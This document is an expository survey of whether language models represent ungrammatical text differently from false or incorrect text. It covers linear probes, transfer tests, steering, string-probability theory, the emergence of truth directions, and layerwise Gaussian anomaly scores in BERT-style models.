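# Do language models represent ill-formed text differently from false or incorrect text?

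## Ill-formed, false and incorrect: the distinctions and how to test for them

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It passes tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the token's hidden state. Hidden states contain much more information than which words are in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the late 2010s catalogued many kinds of information that can be read from hidden states, and looked for properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

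A sentence can be ungrammatical, or grammatical but false. Similarly, a program can fail to run, or run and give the wrong answer. A language model's hidden states might represent these failures differently, or represent only that something is wrong with the text. The difference matters for detecting falsehoods or errors from hidden states, because a detector that can't distinguish a false statement from a typo will flag both.

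### Breaking the rules and failing in other ways

Text is ill-formed when it breaks the rules of the system it belongs to, such as English. The standard example comes from Noam Chomsky's 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are both nonsensical and ill-formed. Ill-formed text can still make sense. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "the boy eat the sandwich", in which the verb doesn't agree with its subject. The meaning is clear, and adding one letter fixes the error.

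"Rome is the capital of France" is grammatical and meaningful, but false. Researchers often study such contrasts with minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the feature under test. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France" are a minimal pair for truth, while "the boy eats the sandwich" and "the boy eat the sandwich" are one for subject-verb agreement.

In code, the rules are those of the programming language. Take a Python function that should add two numbers:

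`def add(a, b): return a + b`

If the colon is missing from `def add(a, b):`, Python's parser, which works out the structure of a program, rejects the text before the program runs. If the function's body is `return a + c` and nothing in the program defines `c`, the text parses, but the program stops with an error when it calls the function. If the body is `return a - b`, the function runs normally and returns −1 for the inputs 2 and 3. This version of `add` is well-formed but incorrect, because it does not add its inputs. The undefined name is an awkward case because it breaks a rule of the language, and so counts as ill-formed, but passes the parser. A reader has to search the rest of the program to be sure that `c` is missing.

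An argument is ill-formed, as an argument, when one of its steps breaks a rule of inference. "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it rained" contains such a step, because a burst pipe would also wet the street. Its conclusion may still be true. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" breaks no rule of inference, but its conclusion is false because its first premise is false. Validity guarantees only that true premises lead to a true conclusion. Ill-formedness is always relative to a system of rules, so the argument about rain can be ill-formed in logic even though its sentences are grammatical English.

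The three kinds of fault also require different knowledge to detect. A reader who knows the grammar can find an agreement error from the sentence alone. Recognizing that Rome is the wrong capital requires knowledge of the world. Recognizing incorrect text requires knowing its purpose. The line `return a - b` is wrong in a function called `add` but right in one called `subtract`, so a model that represents incorrectness itself has to relate the line to a name or an instruction elsewhere in the text.

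### Where the borders are in dispute

"The house eats the sandwich" is harder to classify. It violates a selectional restriction, which is a limit on the kind of thing that can fill a verb's or preposition's slot. "Eat", for example, requires an animate subject. In 1957 Chomsky counted such sentences as grammatical but meaningless, but by 1965 he had moved the restriction into syntax. In the later theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* explains, nouns carry features such as "animate" or "abstract", verbs specify the features they accept, and "sincerity admires the boy" is ungrammatical. His main evidence was that English grammar needs animacy anyway, to rule out "the book who is next to the table".

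There are two influential objections to treating violations of selectional restrictions as ungrammatical. First, Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes and no other fruit, so a syntax that covered every selectional restriction would need a "grape" feature that no other rule of grammar uses. Second, a selectional violation can be embedded in a good sentence, such as "John said that the number two is green", whereas "John said that rides boy the on" is as ill-formed as the string inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most linguists still seem to hold the 1957 view that selectional violations are not syntactic errors, but Li and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted criterion for telling ungrammaticality from semantic anomaly. They avoid relying on one by sorting their test sentences into agreement and inflection errors, selectional violations, and events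 that are merely implausible, such as "the customer served the waitress".

Brain recordings once seemed to offer an independent way to tell semantic anomalies from syntactic ones. Early experiments found a negative voltage about 400 milliseconds after a semantic anomaly and a positive one about 600 milliseconds after a syntactic anomaly. Coleschi points out in *Much Ado About Nonsense* that closer study did not confirm a one-to-one match between signal and type of anomaly, and that music and pictures can also evoke both signals.

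"The number two is blue" is a category mistake, and philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are false. The most popular view is that they are grammatical but meaningless, and so have no truth value. W. V. Quine dismissed this view in 1960 as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". A more serious objection is that whether a sentence is a category mistake can depend on context. "The thing I am thinking about is green" makes sense if the thing is a pen, and it is hard to see how the sentence could lose its meaning because the speaker is thinking of the number two instead.

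Timothy Williamson has a short argument against the view that category mistakes are meaningful but neither true nor false. It uses two ordinary principles: the proposition that p is true if and only if p, and it is false if and only if not p. If the proposition is not true, the first principle implies not-p. If it is also not false, the second implies not-not-p, which contradicts not-p. Anyone who defends the view has to give up the principles, which some philosophers want to do anyway because of the Liar paradox.

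Category mistakes such as "the number two is green" sound just as odd when negated, and presupposition explains this better than the rules of conversation do. If "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, so does "isn't green", which would explain why both sentences sound odd. "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" should then sound acceptable, and it does. A simpler account treats category mistakes as false and attributes their oddity to a conversational rule against asserting what is obviously untrue. But "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously untrue and doesn't sound odd in the same way, and the rule doesn't explain the oddity of "the number two isn't green", which is true on this account. The presupposition account doesn't settle whether category mistakes are false, because its theorists disagree about whether a sentence with a failed presupposition is false or has no truth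 value.

Coleschi defends the hypothesis that some strings sound ungrammatical because they are contradictions, which would blur the line between ill-formed and false text. Take "There are any cookies left", said about a kitchen. On the proposed analysis, "any" brings in every smaller region of the kitchen, so the sentence means that there are cookies in the kitchen but none in any part of it. The obvious objection is that plain contradictions such as "it is raining and it is not raining" are grammatical. One reply is that grammaticality depends only on the logical words, with every other word treated as a blank to be filled independently. If different words fill the two "raining" blanks, the contradiction disappears, but the cookie sentence remains a contradiction whatever words fill its blanks.

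It is also unclear whether nonsense differs from impossibility in kind or only in degree, and *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) does not settle the question. The study used phrases such as "baking a cake inside a freezer", which is impossible, and "baking a cake inside a sigh", which it calls inconceivable. People reliably sorted the two kinds of event, but they rated both as having almost no chance of happening, and the ratings did not separate them. This is evidence against the idea that people simply call the least likely events nonsense. Hu and colleagues compare one possible mechanism to a type error in a program, where an operation receives a kind of data it cannot handle and processing stops.

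Anyone who builds a dataset takes a side in these disputes, knowingly or not. Suppose a classifier that predicts truth from a model's hidden states labels "the house eats the sandwich" false. A researcher who considers the sentence false will count the label as correct, while one who considers it ungrammatical may take it as evidence that ill-formed and false text share a signal. Results on agreement errors and missing colons are easier to interpret because hardly anyone disputes what kind of errors these are.

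### Reading hidden states and changing them

The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts a property of the text. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the practice to 2015 experiments on word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers for single words. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. Because a linear probe does so little computation itself, its success suggests that the hidden states already contain the information in an accessible form.

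One can learn the weights by optimisation on labelled examples or, more crudely, average the hidden states of each class and subtract. If μ₁ is the average for grammatical sentences and μ₀ the average for ungrammatical ones, the difference θ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference-of-means direction, and the probe scores a new sentence by how far its hidden state lies along θ. Some papers call this a mass-mean probe, including Li and Kim (2026), *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Li and Kim chose it for its simplicity, although other probes would have scored higher. When the classes are true and false statements and the direction separates them, it is called a truth direction.

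A probe can be measured by its accuracy or by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can have a high AUC but poor accuracy if all its scores have shifted in one direction.

A transfer test fits a probe on one contrast and tests it on another. If a probe trained only on agreement errors also detects misplaced words, the two kinds of error probably share a signal. Li and Kim found that, averaged over 25 models, grammar probes succeeded on 55.9% of grammar tests and 11.2% of tests of other properties, such as plausibility and truth.

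Probes can find only properties that researchers have labeled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by inspecting the texts that activate it. They can then check whether any feature is active on code with a syntax error and inactive on well-formed code that returns the wrong result.

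The tests described so far are observational. Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. A model may carry information that has no effect on its output. To test for an effect, experimenters can use steering, which means adding to or changing a direction in the hidden states while the model runs and watching how the output changes. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains that such interventions can reveal whether a model uses a feature.

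### What would count as separate representation

A probe that can tell false text from ill-formed text does not by itself show that a model represents falsehood and ill-formedness differently. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can separate two sets of texts using almost any consistent difference between them, including length or vocabulary. String probability, the probability that a model assigns to a whole text token by token, is a particular confound because broken grammar and false content can both lower it. Stronger evidence comes from comparing how hidden states differ between true and false text with how they differ between well-formed and ill-formed text.

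Low transfer between probes is the most common evidence that a model represents two contrasts differently. If a probe trained on true versus false statements performs at chance on grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences, and vice versa, the two contrasts plausibly rest on different signals. But transfer can also fail within a single concept. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits a concept's direction into a part shared by all datasets and a part specific to each. A probe that relies on the specific part will transfer poorly even to another dataset about the same concept. A low figure is therefore weak evidence without a figure for transfer between datasets of the same kind, like the 55.9% that Li and Kim report alongside their 11.2%.

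One can also compare the directions themselves, usually by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses it to measure how far concepts overlap. A value near 1 means the directions are nearly the same, near 0 nearly perpendicular, and near −1 nearly opposite. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so even a modest value such as 0.2 can be a sign of real overlap. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) are plotted on perpendicular axes, but each point's first coordinate determines its second.

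A standard way to test whether a grammar signal is distinct from another property is to subtract their overlap. Li and Kim take the grammar direction θ and the other property's direction φ, and remove from θ the part that lies along φ, leaving θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ. If the remainder still separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, the grammar signal cannot consist entirely of the other property.

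A third test is to compare the layers at which different faults affect the hidden states. Li and colleagues found that agreement errors make hidden states unusual at earlier layers than selectional violations do. This difference suggests that the model detects the two faults by different computations, though later layers could still combine the results into a common signal.

Steering is the most demanding test. If the model represents grammar and truth separately, pushing hidden states along the grammar direction should change how it handles grammar but not how it handles truth, and pushing along the truth direction should do the opposite. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this when the directions barely overlap: in a model whose hidden states are sparse sums of features, changing one of several almost perpendicular features distorts the output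 only slightly. The size of the push matters in practice, because a large enough push in any direction can ruin the model's output, which would look like an effect on grammar.

### An example in two dimensions

In a hypothetical model, each hidden state consists of two numbers. The average hidden state is (1, 1) for true statements, (1, −1) for false statements and (−2, −0.5) for malformed text. The first number mainly tracks form and the second tracks truth. Malformed text happens to average a little below the midpoint between true and false statements on the second number.

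A difference-of-means probe for true against false gets its direction by subtracting the false average from the true average: (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). Its threshold is at the midpoint of the two averages, (1, 0). The probe scores a hidden state by subtracting the midpoint and taking the dot product of the result with the direction. A positive score means "true" and a negative one means "false". For the malformed average, (−2, −0.5), the subtraction gives (−3, −0.5) and the score is −3 × 0 + (−0.5) × 2 = −1, so the probe labels malformed text false.

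A probe fitted to separate true from malformed text has direction (3, 1.5) and midpoint (−0.5, 0.25). Subtracting the midpoint from the false average gives (1.5, −1.25), and the dot product of this with the direction is a score of 4.5 − 1.875 = 2.625. The score is well above zero, so the probe groups false text with true text.

| Average hidden state | True-versus-false probe | True-versus-malformed probe |
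|---|---|---|
| True (1, 1) | +2 | +5.625 |
| False (1, −1) | −2 | +2.625 |
| Malformed (−2, −0.5) | −1 | −5.625 |

In this model, the malformed average is about 3 units from the false average, while the true average is only about 2 units from it. Most of the malformed average's distance does not affect its score on the true-versus-false probe, because the probe multiplies the first number by zero. The score would still be −1 if the malformed average were (1, −0.5), right beside the false one. Someone who saw only the probe's labels might therefore wrongly conclude that the model treats malformed text as a kind of falsehood.

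The two probes transfer differently to each other's task. The true-versus-false probe puts the true and malformed averages on opposite sides of its threshold, which looks like a shared signal. The true-versus-malformed probe puts the true and false averages on the same side of its threshold, so its accuracy at telling true from false is no better than guessing. It still scores the true average above the false one, so the AUC would be 1 if every text sat exactly on its class average. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions is about 0.45.

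Subtracting the overlap, which is the part of (0, 2) that lies along (3, 1.5), leaves the direction (−0.8, 1.6). With the same midpoint, this direction still separates true from false, at +1.6 and −1.6. But the malformed average now also scores +1.6, so its label changes from false to true even though the hidden states have not changed. A two-way probe puts every text on one side of its threshold, including kinds of text it was not fitted on, so its label alone cannot show that two failures share a representation.

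## What next-word prediction and output probabilities lead us to expect

At each position in a training text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The loss has no term for grammar or truth. Most published text contains few agreement errors and few claims that Rome is the capital of France, so the model learns to give both a low probability. It could treat both simply as unlikely text.

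But hidden states also have to help predict later tokens, which depend on the kind of error in the text so far. Someone learning English may have written "The boy eat the sandwich", and their next sentence could well contain a similar mistake. "Rome is the capital of France" may come from a joke or an unreliable website, and the next sentence will probably be grammatical. A model that represented only that the text was unlikely would predict both continuations worse than one that represented the kind of error. Representing the two errors differently should therefore improve prediction, but the gain may be too small to affect what the model learns.

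### Likelihood and grammaticality

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, the linguist Katzir (2023) argues that language models do not distinguish between what is likely and what is grammatical. People can recognise that an improbable sentence is correct or that a probable one is wrong, but he argues that a language model's judgements rest on likelihood alone. He gave GPT-4 the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. The model chose "are", a common word that agrees with the nearby plurals "horses" and "spots" but not with the subject, "duck". Katzir allows that later models may get such examples right, but maintains that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to them. Lecture slides by Katzir (2026) still list correctness versus likelihood as one of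 two architectural considerations about language models.

The duck example is weak evidence for such a general claim. Someone asked for the "better" next word could reasonably give the more usual one, since "better" doesn't specifically mean grammatical. The argument also has a gap, because a judgement based on likelihood can still depend on grammar if the model uses grammatical relations to compute the likelihood. To consistently give "destroys" a higher probability than "destroy" after subjects like "the little duck", a model has to represent the fact that the subject is singular. Hidden states may therefore contain a distinction that is less clear in the final probability. Li and Kim's grammar probes did still work when the ungrammatical sentences used to fit them were more probable than the grammatical ones.

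### How grammar and meaning combine in one probability

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, accept that probability and grammaticality are different things, and work out when one can still be evidence of the other. They imagine a writer who picks a message m and then puts it into words, either following the grammar (g = 1) or making an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

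P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g.

The theory assumes that each message m has exactly one grammatical wording. It treats the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. It also assumes that an error occurs with a small probability ε and takes one of K possible forms. A grammatical string s then gets nearly all its probability from its own message, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m). An ungrammatical string can arise only through error. Each extra error multiplies its probability by about ε/K, so most of the probability comes from messages whose grammatical wording is one error away. For a string with one error, log P(s) ≈ log P(m) + log(ε/K).

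Suppose ε/K is one in a thousand and the message of "the boy eats the sandwich" has a probability of one in a billion. Then "the boy eat the sandwich" has a probability of about one in a trillion. A grammatical sentence with a stranger message, such as "the bishop eats the lantern", could easily be less probable than that. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, likewise assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because English speakers usually write about a single moon.

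This explains why researchers compare minimal pairs. When both sentences have the same message, log P(m) cancels and only the effect of the error remains. The theory predicts that the log probabilities of the two sentences should correlate across pairs, because both depend on the shared message, and that the difference between them should correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found both correlations. When the meanings of the two sentences differed more, the correlation between their probabilities was weaker, as the theory predicts. The correlation with human judgements also weakened in English, but not clearly in Chinese.

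Unpaired sentences should be much harder to separate by probability. A grammatical string is more probable than an unrelated ungrammatical one only if its message is not too much less probable, and message probabilities vary enormously. This theory therefore gives no reason to expect a probability threshold that divides grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even in a model that has learned the grammar well. The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues had argued that such a threshold should exist if probability reflects grammaticality. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B on sentences pooled from five English datasets. The AUC, which is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75, even after adjustments for sentence length and word frequency. The same models gave the grammatical member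 of a minimal pair the higher probability about 80% of the time.

The theory is a better answer to Leivada's objection than to Katzir's. It shows that a model's probabilities can reflect grammar, but in a minimal pair the experimenter holds the message constant, so the result doesn't show that the model separates message from grammar. The theory also has no separate term for truth. "Rome is the capital of France" is the correct wording of an improbable message, so falsehood lowers the probability through P(m), while bad grammar lowers it through ε/K. A model might compute these two factors separately, but its output contains only their product.

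### Why tracking truth can lower the loss

Katzir's objection concerns grammar, but one can also ask why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth at all. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second better.

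They looked for this clustering in MAVEN-FACT, a set of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened according to the text. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", meaning that the text presents them as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the true sentence "the army did not attack" also contains a certain-false event, so the count shows that denied events cluster and is weaker evidence that false statements do.

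The rest of the argument uses an artificial world in which statements cluster by design. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. One example might be "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British", where each phrase stands for one token. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

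When predicting the last token, a model that ignores the first pair has to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the alternatives. A model that checks the first pair can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 after a true pair and spread its probability evenly over all attributes after a false one. If there are very many attributes, checking reduces the average loss by −ρ log ρ − (1−ρ) log(1−ρ), which is one bit per example when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

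Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a model with a single layer makes this check:

1. The layer averages contributions from all the tokens so far. "Capital of France" contributes a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts a component standing for itself.
2. The attribute "Paris" contributes the reverse. It adds the component for "capital of France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". After a true pair, the contributions cancel.
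3. If "Rome" follows "capital of France" instead, nothing cancels. The sum contains the prediction of "Paris", minus "capital of France", plus "capital of Italy", minus the prediction of "Rome". If each component has size 1, the squared length of the sum is 4, compared with 0 for the true pair.
4. The model then normalises the hidden state, dividing it by its length. The hidden state also contains parts that don't depend on the first pair, including a marker of the token's position and the prediction of "British" for Churchill. A false pair makes the hidden state longer, so the division shrinks these parts more.

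The model therefore predicts "British" more strongly after a true pair, and the position marker is larger. A linear probe can use the marker's size to classify the first pair as true or false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation, no linear probe could separate true pairs from false ones in this model's output at the first attribute. "True" here means only that a pair matches the association the model learned in training, so a misconception that dominated the training text would count as true.

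In a version where all the parameters were trained, learning had two phases. Within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the model memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute even in false examples. True and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was quite abrupt. At about the same time, the model stopped confidently predicting the correct attribute after a false pair. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences, in pairs that were either both true or both false, went through the same phases.

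The checks on pretrained models support parts of this account. In Llama 3 8B, the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the difference-of-means direction for truth tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences. In Pythia-6.9B, memorisation rose from under 1% at training step 1,000 to 44% at step 5,000 and 87.5% at the end, while the AUC of a truth probe rose from 0.47 to 0.65 and then 0.83. The phases overlapped much more than in the small model, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation created the truth signal in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one possible origin of truth directions. The Llama test had no condition with ungrammatical but true sentences, so we can't tell whether falsehood in particular lowered the probability or whether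 any faulty context would have done so.

### Would grammatical errors cluster too?

The same reasoning could apply to grammar. Errors probably cluster in some documents, such as learners' essays and badly scanned books, so a model that had seen one error could then assign higher probability to others. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this. Their count covers only whether events happened, and their artificial world has no grammar.

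Clustering alone would not produce separate signals, because it also matters whether the two faults cluster in the same documents. Suppose that 10% of documents are full of grammatical errors and 10% are full of falsehoods, independently of each other. Then 19% of documents have at least one fault. A model that registered only "something is wrong" would expect falsehoods in 10/19 of these, or about 53%. But only 10% of the documents full of grammatical errors are also full of falsehoods, so the model would greatly overestimate the chance of a falsehood after a grammatical error. Separate signals would avoid this mistake. If the same careless writers produced both faults, using a single signal would reduce predictive accuracy much less.

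The one-layer mechanism could even make a truth probe respond to grammatical errors. Its truth signal comes from the length of the mismatch between what the model predicted and what it read, whatever the mismatch is about. If a wrong verb ending left a similar uncancelled remainder, normalisation would shrink the same components. Ravfogel and colleagues' account therefore explains how a truth direction could arise, but it doesn't imply that the direction responds only to truth.

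### Probable, improbable, impossible, inconceivable, ungrammatical

*Shades of Zero*, the study of impossible and inconceivable events by Hu and colleagues, also measured the probabilities that language models assign to descriptions of such events. It used 70 openings such as "chilling a drink using", each with five endings. Probable endings are typical ("ice"), improbable ones are odd but physically possible ("snow"), and impossible ones break physical constraints ("fire"). Inconceivable endings use an abstract or non-physical noun where the phrase needs a physical thing ("yesterday"), which resembles a selectional restriction violation. Ungrammatical endings, included only for the models, usually replace the noun with a verb, adverb or preposition ("onto").

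In one experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. In another, 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. For the models, the researchers measured surprisal, the negative log probability of the ending given the opening, averaged over the ending's tokens. The last column of the table below shows the estimated rise in Llama 3 70B's surprisal from the category in the row above, adjusted for how common each ending is as a phrase.

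| Category | Example ending | People who chose this category | Mean likelihood rating | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 | – |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 | 1.16 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 | 1.40 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 | 1.30 |
| Ungrammatical | onto | not shown to people | not shown to people | 1.95 |

People sometimes confused the categories, calling 24% of the impossible events nonsense and 16% of the inconceivable ones impossible. The models' probabilities separated impossible events from inconceivable ones, while people's likelihood ratings did not. All five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, ranked the five categories in the same order by average probability, with ungrammatical endings the least probable.

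Rare words can't explain the order, because the inconceivable and ungrammatical endings were more common as phrases than the others. Counting which words occur together doesn't explain it alone either, because a model that used only word-sequence counts from 2.6 trillion tokens of text showed no reliable difference among the first four categories and only a small one between inconceivable and ungrammatical endings.

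Across ten snapshots from the training of the model OLMo-7B, ungrammatical endings separated from the others first, then impossible endings from inconceivable ones, and then improbable endings from impossible ones. This fits the idea that models learn which kinds of word fit a slot before they learn what is physically possible, but surprisal alone can't show that the model uses a different computation for each.

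Ungrammatical phrases lie at the far end of the same scale as odd but possible events, with no obvious break where grammar fails. A single signal for "unlikely" would produce these even steps, but so would separate signals that all lower the probability, so we can't infer from the steps which the model has. The study also has no false statements, since "chilling a drink using fire" describes an event without asserting that it happened. Li and Kim, among others, have since looked for directions in hidden states that separate these phrases.

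### What one probability can show about the cause

A low probability means that a text is unexpected under the model, and the probabilities of individual tokens show where, but not why. "The boy eat the sandwich" and "the bishop eats the lantern" could receive the same probability, the first because of its grammatical error and the second because of its implausible meaning. Comparing a minimal pair can reveal the cause, but a detector in ordinary use receives only one text, with no corrected version to compare it with.

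Comparing more probabilities can help explain why a string is improbable. If a model gives "eats" a much higher probability than "eat" after "the boy", the problem with "the boy eat" is probably agreement. Changing the context can also help. An introduction about an alternative history in which Italy conquered France should make "Rome is the capital of France" more probable, because it makes the message more probable, but it should raise the probability of "the boy eat" very little.

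Even a full set of output probabilities doesn't determine how a model represents text internally. Two hidden states can differ in thousands of numbers and still give the next token the same low probability, so equal probabilities don't show that a model represents two faults alike. Unequal probabilities don't show that it represents them in different ways either, because a single internal measure of unexpectedness could produce every step in the *Shades of Zero* results.

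## Anomaly scores at successive layers

Output probabilities come from the last step of a model's computation. An anomaly score computed at every layer could reveal differences between errors that don't show up in the final probability. Li and colleagues computed such scores in 2021 for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The versions they used have 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, which is small by current standards. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words using the context on both sides, so a word's hidden state can reflect the words after it, unlike in a model that predicts each word only from the words before it.

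### How the score works

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of ordinary English, through each model. At each layer, they fitted a Gaussian to the hidden states of all the tokens. A Gaussian is a bell curve, here in 768 dimensions. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The score of a new token with hidden state y is its negative log likelihood:

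G = −log p(y | μ, Σ) = ½d² + ½D log(2π) + ½ log|Σ|

Here D is the number of dimensions and d is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

d = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ))

Within a layer, only the Mahalanobis distance d differs between tokens, so a high score means a large distance. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary text varies little. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

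Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, which average 0 and vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3, and their anomaly scores are about 3.4 and 7.4. The point (−3, 0) has the same Mahalanobis distance and anomaly score as (3, 0), although a linear probe could easily separate them. A model could therefore represent a difference clearly without either side having a high anomaly score. This might well happen with truth, if ordinary text contains enough of both true and false statements.

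Li and colleagues first checked the score on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs that mostly test grammar. RoBERTa's score at layer 11 was higher for the unacceptable sentence in 83.0% of pairs, slightly better than the 80.1% that others had obtained from GPT-2's output probabilities. Accuracy fell to 75.5% with a Gaussian that did not model how the values vary together, apparently because some errors produce values that are normal individually but unusual in combination.

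### Which errors stand out at which layers

The main experiment used twelve sets of sentence pairs, three from BLiMP and the rest from psycholinguistic studies. For six of these sets, the table shows the shares of pairs that RoBERTa ranked correctly by the Gaussian score at layer 11 and by the probability it gave the word when the word was hidden.

| Kind of anomaly | Normal / anomalous word | Gaussian score | Output probability |
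|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 97% | 96% |
| Inflection | The cats won't eat / eating the food | 100% | 100% |
| Selectional violation | The cats won't eat / bake the food | 84% | 100% |
| Selectional violation | The plane landed / laughed on the runway | 91% | 98% |
| Implausible event | Prosecutors accuse defendants / sheriffs of a crime | 49% | 94% |
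| Implausible event | "Checkmate": she was good at chess / monopoly | 58% | 88% |

To compare layers, Li and colleagues divided the average difference in score between paired sentences by the standard deviation of those differences. In RoBERTa, this ratio was large by layers 3 and 4 for agreement and inflection errors, but only from about layer 9 for most selectional violations. For implausible events, it was close to zero at every layer. They concluded that the model uses separate mechanisms to detect different types of anomaly.

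The Gaussian score can miss an implausible event even when the model has the relevant information. RoBERTa's output strongly favoured "defendants" over "sheriffs", but "sheriffs" did not make the hidden states unusual. The two tests are not quite comparable, because the output test hides the word while the Gaussian test shows it. The score did better on one set of implausible events. For pairs such as "Corey's hamster explored / lifted a nearby backpack", it was right 75% of the time, better than chance.

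The evidence that agreement errors stand out at earlier layers than selectional violations is weaker than the RoBERTa result suggests. In BERT and XLNet, only agreement and inflection errors produced a clear gap, so selectional violations did not stand out at a later layer. Even in RoBERTa, one set of selectional violations, such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", stood out as early as the agreement errors. Li and colleagues therefore allow that the relevant division may not be between syntax and semantics.

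Word frequency can also affect the scores. At the lower layers of all three models, rare words were far from the mean and common words were close to it, whether or not they fitted the sentence. This effect faded at higher layers, for reasons that remain unclear. Comparing sentences in pairs removes the influence of the words they share, but replacing a word with a rarer one could still raise the score. The psycholinguistic materials control for frequency, so it is less likely to explain the results.

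None of the twelve sets tests factual falsehood. For example, "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" describes something that is unusual but surely happens. The results concern ill-formed, nonsensical and implausible text, and we can't infer from them how a false sentence like "Rome is the capital of France" would score.

### How far the comparison with the brain holds

The two brain responses described earlier, the negative N400 and the later, positive P600, inspired the experiment. "He spread the warm bread with socks" produces a larger N400 than the same sentence with "butter", whereas an agreement error such as "the boys would eats toast" produces a P600. If the N400 responded to meaning and the P600 to syntax, they might roughly correspond to RoBERTa's late and early layers, respectively.

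*Category Mistakes Electrified* (Mankowitz, 2023) reviews experiments that don't fit this division. In one, Dutch participants read that their country's trains, which are yellow, were "white" or "sour". "White" is false and "sour" is a category mistake, but both produced an N400 with the same timing and nearly the same size. True and sensible sentences can also produce an N400 if a word is unexpected. The sentence "for breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam" violates a selectional restriction but produced a P600, possibly because readers try to repair the syntax so that the eggs are eaten.

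The order of the responses also differs. In the brain, the N400 comes before the P600, while RoBERTa's hidden states respond to agreement errors at earlier layers than to most selectional violations. In *Verbing nouns and nouning verbs*, words of the wrong syntactic category produced an N400 followed by a P600, which is evidence against the idea that people always process syntax first. The brain and RoBERTa are alike only in that some kinds of anomaly tend to produce different responses, with exceptions in both.

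A single probability could also produce two responses. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022) divides a word's surprisal into two parts: the surprise under a quick, approximate interpretation of the sentence, which corresponds to the N400, and the discrepancy between that interpretation and the actual words, which corresponds to the P600. This resembles attributing a string's low probability to an improbable message or to an error in expressing it.

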